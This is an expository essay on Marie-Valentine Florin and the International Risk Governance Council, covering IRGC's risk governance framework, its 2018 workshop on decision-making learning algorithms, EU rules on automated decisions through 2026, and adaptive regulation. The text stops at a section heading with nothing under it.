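# Marie-Valentine Florin and the Governance of AI Risks

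## Florin, IRGC and the Risk Governance Framework

Marie-Valentine Florin ran the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss foundation that advised governments and companies on how to deal with risk. She also ran its sister centre at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. IRGC closed in 2023, and Florin has since retired. IRGC's work covered many technologies, from nuclear reactors to gene editing. From 2018 it also published on learning algorithms, deepfakes and European AI regulation, applying ideas about risk that it had developed long before.

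Those ideas are called risk governance, a wider term than risk management, which deals mainly with choosing and carrying out measures against a risk. In the introduction to IRGC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), Florin defined risk governance as all the actors, rules, conventions and processes through which people collect, analyse and communicate information about a risk and then decide what to do. On this view, risk governance includes who gets consulted and whose worries count.

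### Florin's career and IRGC's twenty years

Florin studied public policy and management at Sciences Po in Paris, and later took diplomas in marketing strategy, sustainable development and environmental diplomacy. From 1984 to 1999, according to IRGC's staff biography, *Marie-Valentine Florin*, she worked for an international firm in socio-cultural research and marketing. She then helped local authorities with sustainable development until she joined IRGC in 2006. According to an EPFL profile, she is a Fellow of the Society for Risk Analysis and sat on an advisory committee for the World Economic Forum's Global Risk Report from 2015 to 2021.

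IRGC was then three years old. Its history comes mostly from people who took part in it. One such account, *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), describes how a group of business, government and academic leaders met informally at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland and concluded that nobody could simply "manage" or "control" many of the risks they were discussing. The Swiss government helped create a foundation in Geneva in 2003, and public agencies, the reinsurer Swiss Re and several energy companies supported it. IRGC brought scientists, officials and companies together on neutral ground, usually in workshops, and published reports for informed non-experts.

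After almost a decade, the Swiss state secretariat for education and research reviewed the foundation and proposed that an academic institution take it in. EPFL agreed to create a centre, and in June 2012 the foundation's secretariat moved from Geneva to Lausanne, with Florin by then as managing director. EPFL provided most of the money from then on. IRGC's *Annual Report 2018* (2019) describes the organisation as two independent entities since 2016: the International Risk Governance Center, which belonged to EPFL, and the International Risk Governance Council, the original foundation. Florin ran both, and both were small. At the end of 2022 the EPFL team consisted of Florin and two colleagues.

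Florin announced in April 2023, in the foreword to IRGC's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), that the centre would close in July and its activities would return to the foundation. She wrote that IRGC was "too small to pretend it can be relevant everywhere", and wondered whether its job was done. The centre stopped work on 31 July 2023, as a notice from EPFL confirms, and the foundation did not continue for long without it. Morgan and colleagues attribute the closure to a lack of money. IRGC struggled to find additional funders because it was an academic body that acted as a think tank and because it wrote for an international audience. After exploring a merger with other Swiss bodies, its board transferred the remaining assets to an energy laboratory at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal research centre.

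### Who wrote the work on AI

Much of IRGC's published work on AI was collective. The clearest exception is a short article by Florin (2022), in *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*, published under her name alone. Even that article drew on a longer 2021 report that IRGC produced for Trigger, an EU-funded research project on Europe's part in global governance. The first recommendation listed in EPFL's *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems in Europe* is to make algorithmic decision-making a priority for regulators.

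Florin also co-wrote two chapters in a guide to resilience and the 2017 introduction to IRGC's Risk Governance Framework, which includes a short case on automated cars. IRGC issued its 2018 report on decision-making algorithms and its 2019 brief on deepfakes in its own name, however, after workshops with outside experts. James Larus, the computer scientist who served as the centre's academic director, also helped turn IRGC towards AI. He wrote in the 2019 annual report, "I confess responsibility for pulling some of IRGC's focus" to computer security and artificial intelligence.

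IRGC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) opens with an unsigned essay that drew heavily on conversations among IRGC's advisory board. A year later Florin referred to its passages on Covid-19 as things she had "mentioned", so she probably wrote at least part of it. The essay describes growing concern among regulators that "something must be done" about AI, but says it was far from clear what.

Florin's signed forewords are the best source for her own views. In a letter of January 2022, printed in IRGC's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), she called AI a driver of social change that could cause systemic risks if people governed it badly. She worried that organisations acted automatically on machine-learning results, with little human control, and that the benefits made everyone careless. She wrote that "we take what we like, performance and convenience" and ignore the rest, even where privacy or non-discrimination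 is at stake. By April 2023 generative AI had arrived, and Florin asked, without answering, whether the draft European and American rules were already falling behind the new algorithms. She offered the more general advice that people who learn to work with uncertainty will cope better with whatever comes.

### The framework, phase by phase

That advice is based on the Risk Governance Framework, IRGC's general procedure for handling a risk. IRGC published it as a white paper in 2005. Its main author was Ortwin Renn, a risk researcher at the University of Stuttgart, who chaired the team that developed it. Florin and Bürkler summarized the framework in *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (2017), which is officially cited as IRGC (2017). After a workshop in Potsdam in October 2016, they clarified some concepts and added recent examples, but did not change Renn's fundamental concepts.

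IRGC defines risk by both the uncertainty about the consequences of an activity or event and the severity of those consequences for something that people value. People who value different things can therefore see different risks in the same facts.

The procedure has four phases. In **pre-assessment**, the people involved decide what the problem is. They ask who has a stake in it, how each party frames it, which laws and methods already apply, and what the inquiry should cover. Florin and Bürkler illustrate this with the American subprime crisis. Critics concentrated on banks and failing regulation, but an early, broader assessment would also have considered the political pressure to extend home ownership and the opacity of the financial products.

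**Appraisal** gathers knowledge through a risk assessment and a concern assessment. The risk assessment covers the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. The concern assessment uses the social sciences to find out what different groups believe, fear and want. IRGC treats the concern assessment as a key feature of the framework, and gives the North Sea herring fishery as a case where the two assessments worked together. Regulators ignored early warnings and the fishery collapsed in 1975. When stocks fell dangerously low again in 1995, regulators imposed quotas quickly. They had better science by then, and they had studied the concerns of the fishermen and involved them in the decision. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure.

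In **characterisation and evaluation**, the parties first work out what sort of knowledge they have about the risk. They then judge whether it is acceptable (needing no further reduction), tolerable (worth running for its benefits if it is reduced) or intolerable (to be avoided altogether). These judgements are social and political as well as technical, which is why some countries gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident while others went on building reactors.

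**Management** means generating options, comparing them, choosing one, carrying it out and checking the results. The typical failures are institutional: no one is legally responsible, those who decide never feel the effects, or no one revisits the decision when new knowledge emerges. IRGC wants different people to be responsible for appraisal and for management, so that those who study a risk do not adjust their findings to suit a preferred policy.

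Communication runs through all four phases, as do stakeholder involvement and attention to social context, and it has to go in both directions. The 2017 text gives the example of L'Aquila in Italy, where a commission of experts met six days before the 2009 earthquake. The scientists told officials that the evidence was uncertain, but the officials told residents to stay calm.

### Simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks

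The most useful part of the framework for guiding action is its classification of risks by the state of knowledge about them. Each class calls for a different response and a wider range of participants than the last.

| Class | Where the difficulty lies | Example | Response | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Little dispute about the remedy | Car accidents and seat belts | Routine measures, such as a law | Regulators and industry experts |
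| Complex | Causes are hard to identify and quantify | Failures in large electricity grids | Scientific modelling, and safeguards that hold even if understanding is imperfect | Outside scientists join |
| Uncertain | Data are missing, unclear or poor | Release of new organisms | Precaution (no irreversible steps) and resilience (readiness for surprises) | Affected groups join |
| Ambiguous | People interpret or value the risk differently | Growth hormones for cattle | Discussion that builds tolerance and tries to reconcile views | Civil society joins |

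Most risks combine several of these classes, and a risk can change class over time. Misclassifying a risk can lead to a public debate that wastes everyone's time on a routine fault, or leave a conflict of values to a closed panel of experts, who cannot settle it.

The last two classes overlap more than they appear to in the table. IRGC also counts disagreement about how likely or severe a harm is as ambiguity, and people often disagree about likelihood because data are missing. One way to separate the two classes is to ask whether perfect data would end the dispute.

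### An illustration: software that screens CVs

In a hypothetical case that does not come from IRGC, a company receives thousands of job applications a year and buys software to rank them. The software has learned from records of past hires, and recruiters interview only the people near the top of the list.

In pre-assessment, the company sees the software as a way to cut hiring costs, while applicants see a machine that may reject them for reasons nobody can explain. The parties have to decide whether the problem is only the software's ranking or also recruiters' habit of trusting it. They also have to decide whether to compare the software with an ideal or with human recruiters, who have their own biases. If the company defines the risk as "wasted interviews", the parties may never discuss a bias against older applicants.

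Appraisal then consists of a risk assessment and a concern assessment. In the risk assessment, the hazard is a systematic error in the ranking. Exposure grows with the number of applicants, and also if many employers buy the same product. The most vulnerable applicants are those with few other ways to find work. An auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or a career break and compare the scores. In the concern assessment, the company asks applicants, staff and recruiters what they would object to, and some may object more to the automation itself than to its errors.

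Characterisation shows that this one product carries all four kinds of risk. A simple risk is that the software cannot read certain file formats, which the vendor fixes. A complex one is that postcodes, schools and hobbies may together act as a stand-in for ethnic origin, though specialists can trace the effect by testing. The uncertain risk concerns the applicants the company rejected. The company knows how its recruits turned out but not how the others would have done, so it cannot tell how many good applicants it loses, or whether it loses more of them from one group. It could collect some of the missing data by hiring a few people at random from lower down the list and following their work for a year.

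People can disagree about fairness even when the data are perfect. Suppose a company knows exactly which applicants can do a job. Two groups of 100 people apply for 90 interview places, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second are capable. A faultless ranking gives every capable applicant an interview, but the interview rate is 60 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other. If the company insists on equal rates, it interviews 45 people from each group, turning away 15 capable people from the first and interviewing 15 from the second who could not do the job. Some will call the first result fair because it follows ability, while others will call it unfair because the gap in ability may come from unequal schooling. This dispute is ambiguous in IRGC's sense because it remains open despite complete information about the applicants, and collecting more data would only delay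 settling it.

At the evaluation stage, the company might judge the software tolerable for sorting applications but not for rejecting people automatically. Its management plan would match each measure to the class of risk. The company would fix the file formats, have outside specialists test each new version, and start with one department so it could still withdraw. It would discuss the fairness criterion with staff representatives and applicants' groups, and publish the choice and the reasons for it. Communication would include telling applicants what the company does not know, especially about the people it rejected.

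### A generic procedure without the force of law

This procedure does not specify which idea of fairness the company should adopt. A critic can fairly object that the framework is generic enough to apply equally well to fishing and software, and that a company can ignore it without legal penalty.

IRGC conceded the first point, calling the framework a generic resource for each organisation to tailor to its own needs. Florin wrote in the letter of January 2022 that none of IRGC's approaches offered ready-made solutions, "making them both demanding to use and valuable". This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a weaker one against a user in bad faith. The unsigned essay of 2020 describes the process as neutral and leaves the organisation using it free to set the goal, and Florin repeated in 2023 that risk governance was "primarily a neutral process". IRGC attached principles of good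 governance to the process, including transparency, accountability and fairness, but could not enforce them, so an employer that had already decided to keep its software could go through every phase and still keep it.

Other bodies, some with real authority, adopted the framework and adapted it. IRGC lists as examples a 2016 manual on risk analysis for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, which credits the 2005 white paper with "fundamental concepts", and the European Commission's guidance for its own rule-making, which uses the framework as a source. An EU-funded project reworked it for the European Food Safety Authority. Morgan and colleagues add that researchers in China have applied it to subjects from pollution to campus bullying, and that the OECD and the EU often adapted IRGC's advice to their own circumstances. A former OECD director called IRGC "the scout before the caravan", meaning that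 it guided the people who write policy without giving them a finished text. If that is right, the framework's lack of legal force matters less, because other bodies were always going to write the law.

It is hard to say how much difference this made. In their retrospective, Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that they found it difficult to move beyond anecdotes and measure impact. They are also insiders, many of whom spent years keeping IRGC going. IRGC counted 250 citations on Google Scholar in 2018, which is evidence that people read the work but not that it prevented any harm. There is even less evidence for AI. One of the retrospective's six case histories covers automated vehicles, but the work on algorithms and deepfakes is only mentioned in a list. Morgan and colleagues also note that governments rarely invited IRGC to advise at the national level, where many regulations originate.

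The same authors record a complaint from the opposite side, from people who thought that IRGC slowed innovation by drawing attention to neglected risks. They write in a note that this was particularly true of global AI governance, where some technical experts felt that existing regulations on AI risks were holding innovation back. They give no names or figures, and those experts were objecting to regulations, which bind companies, while IRGC's framework never did. The authors reply that IRGC tried to raise risks before it was too late to act on them, and that technologies often fail to develop as expected because people ignored the risks at the start.

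## Algorithms that learn and decide

In July 2018 IRGC gathered 30 people at a conference centre near Zurich to discuss how to govern algorithms that make decisions. The Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer's research arm, hosted the workshop and helped pay for it. Kujtesë Bejtullahu Michalopoulos, of EPFL IRGC, wrote the centre's report on the workshop, *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018). Florin and Gilles Dubochet, a colleague at EPFL, contributed to the text and edited it.

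The guest list probably influenced what the group noticed. Nine attendees worked for insurers, and others came from the OECD, HSBC, the data company Palantir and several universities. Apart from one member of a privacy group, nobody on the list represented the people such systems make decisions about, such as patients, defendants or loan applicants. In the terms of IRGC's own Risk Governance Framework, the workshop was better placed to assess risks than concerns.

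### What learning changes

EPFL IRGC studied what it called decision-making learning algorithms (DMLAs), which it defined as information systems that use data and advanced computation, including machine learning, to advise people, recommend an action or send commands to an automated system. Engineers write the rules of a traditional program, whereas a DMLA's behaviour comes from its data and learning method. A bank's traditional program might refuse a loan to anyone who has missed two payments, and a regulator could read that rule and object to it. A learning system derives its rule from past loans, and the rule may consist of thousands of numerical weights that nobody chose individually.

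A regulator therefore has to judge the system mostly by its results, and the participants admitted that they did not quite know how to test algorithms that learn and adapt. The difficulty depends largely on when the learning takes place. If a developer trains a system, tests it and releases a fixed version, a regulator can license each version much as it licenses a drug. If the system keeps learning in use, the version making decisions six months later is not the version that passed the test. The report tends not to distinguish these cases. It describes algorithms that "self-evolve", but its definition also covers systems that stop learning once released, and much of what it says about the risk of unpredictable change does not apply to them.

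They sort the risks by origin: the method, the degree of human control, the field in which an organisation uses the system, and the purposes of the people behind it. This is more useful than a list of harms because each origin calls for a different remedy. Better data can improve a poor medical diagnosis, but it won't protect citizens whose government uses an accurate system to spy on them.

### Small error rates in large populations

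Even a tiny error rate can harm many people when a system screens a whole population. The report gives the example of SKYNET, a program for finding terrorist couriers from smartphone data, and describes it as a proposal to the US National Security Agency. EPFL IRGC, drawing on work by Zweig, Wenzelburger and Krafft, put the program's false-alarm rate at 0.008 per cent, or eight in every 100,000 innocent people. At that rate, screening 55 million people would wrongly flag 4,400.

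The share of flagged people who are really couriers depends on how many couriers there are. The table below uses hypothetical numbers and the generous assumption that the program catches every courier.

| Assumed couriers among 55 million people | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are couriers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,400 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4,400 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 4,400 | 18.5% |

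If there are 100 couriers, about one in 45 of the people flagged is a courier. That is still far better than picking people at random, which would find a courier once in 550,000 tries. An agency could reasonably use such a list to decide where to look next, but detaining people because they were on it would be indefensible.

A single accuracy figure can also hide where the errors fall. One example in the paper is an algorithm that predicts hospital visits from past insurance claims and does well overall but may mislead insurers about the elderly. To take invented numbers, suppose a model is right for 98 per cent of younger patients, who make up nine-tenths of the total, and for 68 per cent of older ones. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, even though it is wrong for almost a third of older patients.

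### Machines and people as decision-makers

A system that makes mistakes may still be better than what it replaces, so the participants wanted to compare DMLAs with present practice as well as with an ideal.

Machines and people make different kinds of errors. EPFL IRGC warned that DMLAs might make fewer errors in total, but worse ones by the standards that people apply to each other. Suppose doctors miss 50 of 1,000 tumours and a program misses 30, but ten of those 30 are large tumours that any student would have spotted. Patients may reasonably hesitate to rely on the program, and a hospital cannot tell from the totals alone how much weight to give those ten.

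The authors also suspected that people forgive a human decision-maker they can empathise with more readily than a program with a better record, but they offered no experiment to support this hypothesis. They feared that the public would reject a good technique at its first failure, and suggested public benchmarks and certification as a safeguard. Rejecting a technique after one glaring failure can be rational, though, because the failure may reveal that the developers misunderstood how their own system works.

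In some fields, present practice is only a partial benchmark. A court never finds out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. A program trained on court records has the same gap in its data, much as the hiring software did. The participants therefore wanted engineers to plan for failures as well as reduce them. Engineers could set "guard-rails", limits that a system cannot cross, and prove that these limits hold. For instance, a lending program might be unable to charge interest above a set rate, whatever it learns.

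### Bias and the data needed to find it

Deleting sensitive information does not remove bias, because other data can serve as a proxy for it, as postcodes could in the hiring example. The office-supply chain Staples once gave online discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. Customers on low incomes tended to live further away and so paid more, although the pricing rule was based on distance, not income. Removing a proxy can also discard useful information, such as the postcodes a home insurer needs to estimate flood risk.

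EPFL IRGC described an "almost paradoxical situation" that can arise when organisations delete sensitive data. Suppose a lender deletes ethnic origin from its files and later finds that it refuses 30 per cent of applicants in some postcodes and 10 per cent in others. It needs the deleted information to learn whether the refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes this harder because it requires organisations to say in advance why they are using personal data and to use no more than they need. But they may discover which data were relevant only after a learning system has processed them.

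The report asked whether people would accept the use of sensitive data to check for bias, and whether the law would have to change. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, passed two years earlier. The Act already let providers of "high-risk" systems process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends the permission, with the same safeguards, to providers and users of other AI systems.

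This resolves much of the legal side of the paradox, but only for organisations that want to look for bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the extended permission does not oblige them to look. A company that suspects it would find bias can therefore choose not to check, unless another law requires it to.

### Explanation and performance

A program trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die learned that patients with asthma were more likely to survive. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The program's score on past records would not have revealed this danger, but an explanation of which facts drove the prediction might have.

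The most accurate method for a task, however, may be too complex for anyone to follow, and a developer who insists on a simpler one may lose accuracy. EPFL IRGC proposed weighing explanation against performance according to how the decisions affect people. Under its proposal, the need for explanation fades with time if the system performs well and its decisions have a lasting good effect on people's lives, but it is worth giving up some performance for a better explanation when the effects are serious and negative.

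This rule is harder to apply than it looks, because one system usually produces both kinds of outcome. A bank uses the same model to approve some loan applicants and refuse others, and it has to choose the model before it knows who will be refused. To follow the rule, it must therefore choose a model suited to the applicants it will refuse.

The paper distinguished three kinds of explanation. A local explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision, a global one describes how the system weighs factors in general, and a counterfactual one identifies what would have changed the result, such as a slightly higher income. Any of them can mislead, and participants worried that a company might construct a convenient story after the event, or that a detailed explanation would help people cheat the system. They also conceded that human decision-makers do not explain themselves fully or accurately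 either.

### In, on and off the loop

The report classifies human control by the position of a person relative to the "loop" in which a system makes decisions:

- **In the loop:** the algorithm stops at some point and hands the decision to a person, who instructs it how to proceed.
- **On the loop:** the algorithm acts but informs a supervisor, who can change the decision or take over.
- **Off the loop:** nobody can take control, either because the designers provided for no supervisor or because the decision is irreversible.

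When a person is on the loop, the machine does the routine work and the person steps in if something goes wrong. This is difficult in high-speed trading, where an algorithm can order trades worth millions in a fraction of a second. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to judge an order can judge only 360 an hour. EPFL IRGC concluded that many systems of this sort make so many decisions that the person is, in practice, off the loop.

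In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle at night. According to the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which the report quotes, the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of her path. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. The car did not brake, because Uber had disabled computer-controlled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to act but had not designed the system to alert them.

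By IRGC's definition, the operator was hardly on the loop, since that position requires the algorithm to inform a supervisor. Even with an alarm, the operator would have had only 1.3 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. Uber had moved an emergency function from the machine to a person who lacked the means to perform it. The report concluded, more cautiously, that the middle levels of driving automation, in which a person monitors the software or waits to take over, are the hardest to put into practice.

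The category "off the loop" has a weakness too. The authors put irreversible decisions in it and give the launch of nuclear missiles as an example, but a president who orders a launch is fully in control when giving the order. It would be clearer to ask whether a person learns of a system's decision while there is still time to change it. The trading supervisor usually does not learn in time, and neither did Uber's operator.

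### The field of use and the people behind the system

How good a system must be depends on what people already expect in its field. EPFL IRGC asked whether an automated diagnosis should equal or surpass current medical practice, and whether a learning system in an aircraft should be as reliable as existing avionics. Medicine and aviation have benchmarks and long experience of grave failures. In criminal justice the standard is due process, so a program could predict reoffending better than any judge and still be unacceptable if defendants could not challenge it. Newer fields may have no standard, and the participants wanted companies, regulators and the public to work one out together.

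An algorithm's purpose matters as much as its performance. The report describes a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* in which an algorithm estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress, and the resulting scores helped decide whom to dismiss. Capable teachers could lose their jobs, and others had an incentive to put their scores before their pupils. Better statistics might have made the scores fairer but would not have removed that incentive. The report also mentions China's experiments with ranking citizens. Greater accuracy could make matters worse there, because a government that ranks people more precisely can control them more tightly.

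### Liability and "many hands"

When a learning system causes harm, the people who might be responsible include the programmers, the suppliers of the data, the manufacturer, the operator and the user. The report calls this the problem of "many hands". In the Uber crash, for example, one could blame the engineers whose software misclassified the pedestrian, the managers who accepted a car that neither braked nor gave a warning, or the operator who was supposed to be watching. If nobody can explain how the system reached its decision, each of them finds it easier to deny responsibility.

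The problem is older than machine learning. The report's other example is a 2007 accident in which a Toyota Camry accelerated without the driver intending it, killing one person and injuring another. It took investigators great effort to establish what had gone wrong in the car's tangled software. Swiss Re's *Focus*, a case study on algorithmic decision-making, reports that the company's 2017 review of emerging risks included a theme called "Blame your robot", on how AI might shift liability.

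EPFL IRGC described a British solution for automated vehicles. The insurer pays the victim first, so the victim does not have to wait while experts argue over the code. The insurer can then try to recover the money from others who contributed to the accident, such as the manufacturer. It may pay less, or nothing, if the user altered the software without permission or failed to install a safety-critical update. But the arrangement depends on motor insurance, and a person refused a job by a biased program has no equivalent policy to claim on. More broadly, EPFL IRGC suggested developing liability field by field, so that a company that misses an established standard is liable for the result, though this helps only where a standard exists.

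### Adoption and the law since 2018

The workshop participants thought that few organisations were using DMLAs in 2018, and that most were still exploring what was possible, apart from technology giants, certain governments and some innovators in industry. That description is out of date. Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's ministry of social affairs, told consumers that companies were increasingly using AI in their everyday decisions. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) lists credit, insurance, jobs and housing among the affected areas. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, campaigns for stronger rights and has an interest in stressing the problem, but it lists areas that the participants could still treat largely as prospects.

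Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2018 scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and one participant said the law was "far from settled".

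The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of this in December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee formally makes the decision but nearly always follows the score.

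In February 2025 the court decided a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a cheap contract. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could be, which is close to the report's counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

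These rights still apply only to decisions that are automated in the court's sense. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, since under recital 171 it is enough that a decision is based "mainly" on the output of certain high-risk systems. But it is unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a chapter that was not postponed, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. A company could argue that nobody can claim a right concerning high-risk systems until the rules that define them apply. A rejected applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it.

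One reason for the delay was a shortage of the technical standards the workshop had called for. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and objects that the amendment only gave Brussels more time.

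The delay also affects which systems the rules will cover. Under the European Union's amended text, a high-risk system already in use before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court may have to decide when the design of an algorithm that keeps learning has changed.

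## Emerging risks, adaptive regulation and the case of deepfakes

Regulators often have to act on a technology before anyone understands it well, and the law's struggle with algorithms that keep learning is one example. Florin worked on this problem before turning to algorithms. According to EPFL's catalogue, Florin and Chabane Mazri wrote IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015), although IRGC issued them in its own name.

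### What makes a risk "emerging"

IRGC defines an emerging risk as a new risk, or a familiar one that becomes apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. Such a risk can come from a new product whose effects are poorly understood, as with nanomaterials. It can also come from a system whose parts are understood but whose interactions are not, such as a large energy or communications network. Risks can emerge from established technologies too when circumstances change, for example when equipment ages or operators become overconfident. A risk is no longer emerging once people know enough to handle it routinely, so the same risk can be familiar to one manager and emerging to another.

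The guidelines use a short calculation to show the limits of ordinary forecasting. A forecaster faces five turning points in a row, and at each one the most likely outcome has a probability of 0.8. The chance that all five most likely outcomes occur is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. The most probable future therefore has about a two-in-three chance of not happening, even when the forecaster knows every probability, and nobody knows them all for an emerging risk.

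IRGC therefore built its procedure on scenarios. It has five steps:

1. **Make sense of the present and explore the future.** Staff look for early signs of change and filter them by the organisation's exposure, the possible impact and the time left to prepare.
2. **Develop scenarios.** They work out several ways in which each threat might unfold, and mark the points at which someone could intervene.
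3. **Generate options and choose a strategy.** Senior managers decide what to do and when.
4. **Implement the strategy.** They assign money, responsibilities and rewards.
5. **Review.** They drop the risk, hand it over to routine management or keep watching it.

A "conductor" coordinates the work and makes sure it reaches the people in charge. The guidelines cite Kodak as a warning. Its engineers developed digital photography in the 1970s, but film was so profitable that managers saw no need to invest in the new products, and the company went bankrupt in 2012.

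At the third step, an organisation can combine six options. It can act on the causes of the risk, as the EU's chemicals law does by making companies share what they know about a substance. It can take precautions, which may mean avoiding the activity. It can make itself less vulnerable, change how much risk it is willing to bear, or use ordinary risk management if the risk is a familiar one in a new context. Or it can only monitor the risk. When there are no reliable probabilities, IRGC recommends a strategy that performs acceptably in many futures over one that performs best in a single future.

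The procedure suits an organisation that wants to protect itself. It filters threats mainly by their effect on the organisation's own business and values, so a company whose software harms outsiders could follow all five steps and still drop that harm from its list. IRGC suggests fairness as a criterion for judging options, but organisations consider options only for the threats they keep, so protecting outsiders is a job for regulators.

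### Planned adaptive regulation

In January 2016 IRGC held a conference at University College London on how regulators could keep up with new technology. Florin compiled the conference report, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), which sets two conditions for planned adaptive regulation. From the start, regulators must commit to re-examining a rule and, if necessary, changing it, and they must arrange to collect new information for those reviews. An expiry date alone is not enough, because lawmakers may reach it knowing no more than when they passed the rule. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules in 2026 does not qualify either, because lawmakers had no data on the effects of rules that had never applied.

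The European Medicines Agency came closer with a pilot project launched in 2014. Under the scheme, the agency first licenses a drug for a limited group of patients, such as those with the greatest unmet need, and extends the licence as evidence accumulates. Such schemes are uncommon. A 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental regulation, quoted in the conference report, found only five programmes that tried to adapt rules routinely.

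One obstacle is the cost of monitoring. Someone has to pay for the research and keep it independent of the companies it concerns. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the organisers, thought that research was often the weaker part of existing adaptive systems, including American air quality standards, which regulators must by law review periodically.

Adaptive regulation can also make policy unstable. A company may put off building a factory if the rules could change before the investment pays off. Kenneth Oye of MIT said that companies fear revisions will only tighten the rules, and that regulators dislike reopening standards they fought hard to win. A planned review can also put the whole policy at risk. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars through 2025 and scheduled a review for 2017. Oil prices then fell, which weakened the economic case for the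 targets, and John Graham of Indiana University warned that the review might be politically difficult.

IRGC replied that some instability is unavoidable because the technology keeps changing, and that companies can plan for a scheduled review more easily than for a sudden overhaul after a crisis. This argument is convincing if regulators announce in advance what evidence would change the rule. If regulators can rewrite it for any reason, the schedule mainly helps companies time their lobbying.

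### Admitting self-driving cars before they are perfect

Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, presented a bolder case for learning by doing at the same conference. Kalra's argument about self-driving cars can be set out in five steps:

1. Human drivers kill and injure people at a well-documented rate.
2. If regulators wait for perfect machines, those deaths and injuries continue in the meantime.
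3. Regulators should therefore consider admitting self-driving cars once they are somewhat safer than human drivers, perhaps starting with the least safe drivers.
4. The cars improve faster if they are on the road.
5. It may therefore save lives overall to admit them even before they are quite as safe as the safer human drivers.

The first three steps seem sound, provided regulators can measure how safe the cars are. Whether the last is sound depends on how fast the cars improve, and the regulator has to decide before knowing that. Suppose a group of drivers causes 100 deaths a year and the cars replacing them would cause 110 in the first year. If that number then falls by 15 each year, the cars cause 400 deaths over five years, compared with 500 for the drivers. If it falls by only two each year, they cause 530.

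The totals also do not show who bears the risk. Even in the favourable case, ten more people die in the first year, and some of them may be pedestrians who never agreed to take part, like the woman killed by an Uber test car in 2018. The fourth step is also much weaker if developers can learn as much from supervised trials as from general use.

IRGC itself proposed the more modest step of having regulators adapt vehicle rules incrementally, using databases of accidents and incidents to revise them.

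### Three strategies for digital technology

*Governance Strategies for a Sustainable Digital World* (Linkov, Trump and colleagues, 2018) applies adaptive governance to big data, AI and distributed ledgers (shared transaction records such as blockchains). It compares three strategies that ministers had considered at an OECD meeting in June 2017. Florin, one of the four authors, contributed to the discussion of the technologies, while Linkov and Trump conceived the discussion of governance.

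Under laissez-faire, companies find their own solutions and the government intervenes only in the most serious cases. This leaves nobody with the authority to enforce good practice, and large corporations may become powerful enough to frustrate public policy. Under a precautionary strategy, the government sets requirements in advance and accepts a technology only after someone has shown how to use it safely. This may prevent irreversible harm, but hackers can find new weaknesses faster than regulated systems can fix them, and countries with lighter rules may take more of the economic benefits. Under stewardship, officials watch the technology closely and work with companies on good practice, but step in only when a threat requires it.

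The authors recommend none of these approaches over the others. They leave the choice to each government, according to its culture, customs and economic needs, and urge it to govern adaptively whichever it chooses. But they list drawbacks for laissez-faire and precaution and none for stewardship, which suggests they prefer it. Stewardship has a drawback too, because officials can intervene in time only if they see the threat coming, and companies hold much of the relevant data.

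The claim that adaptation works with any strategy is also too strong. Adaptation needs a steady supply of evidence, and under laissez-faire nobody has to provide it. Linkov and colleagues suggest voluntary codes of conduct that participants revise as needed, but a company that discovers an embarrassing failure in its own product has little reason to report it.

### When there is no time to learn

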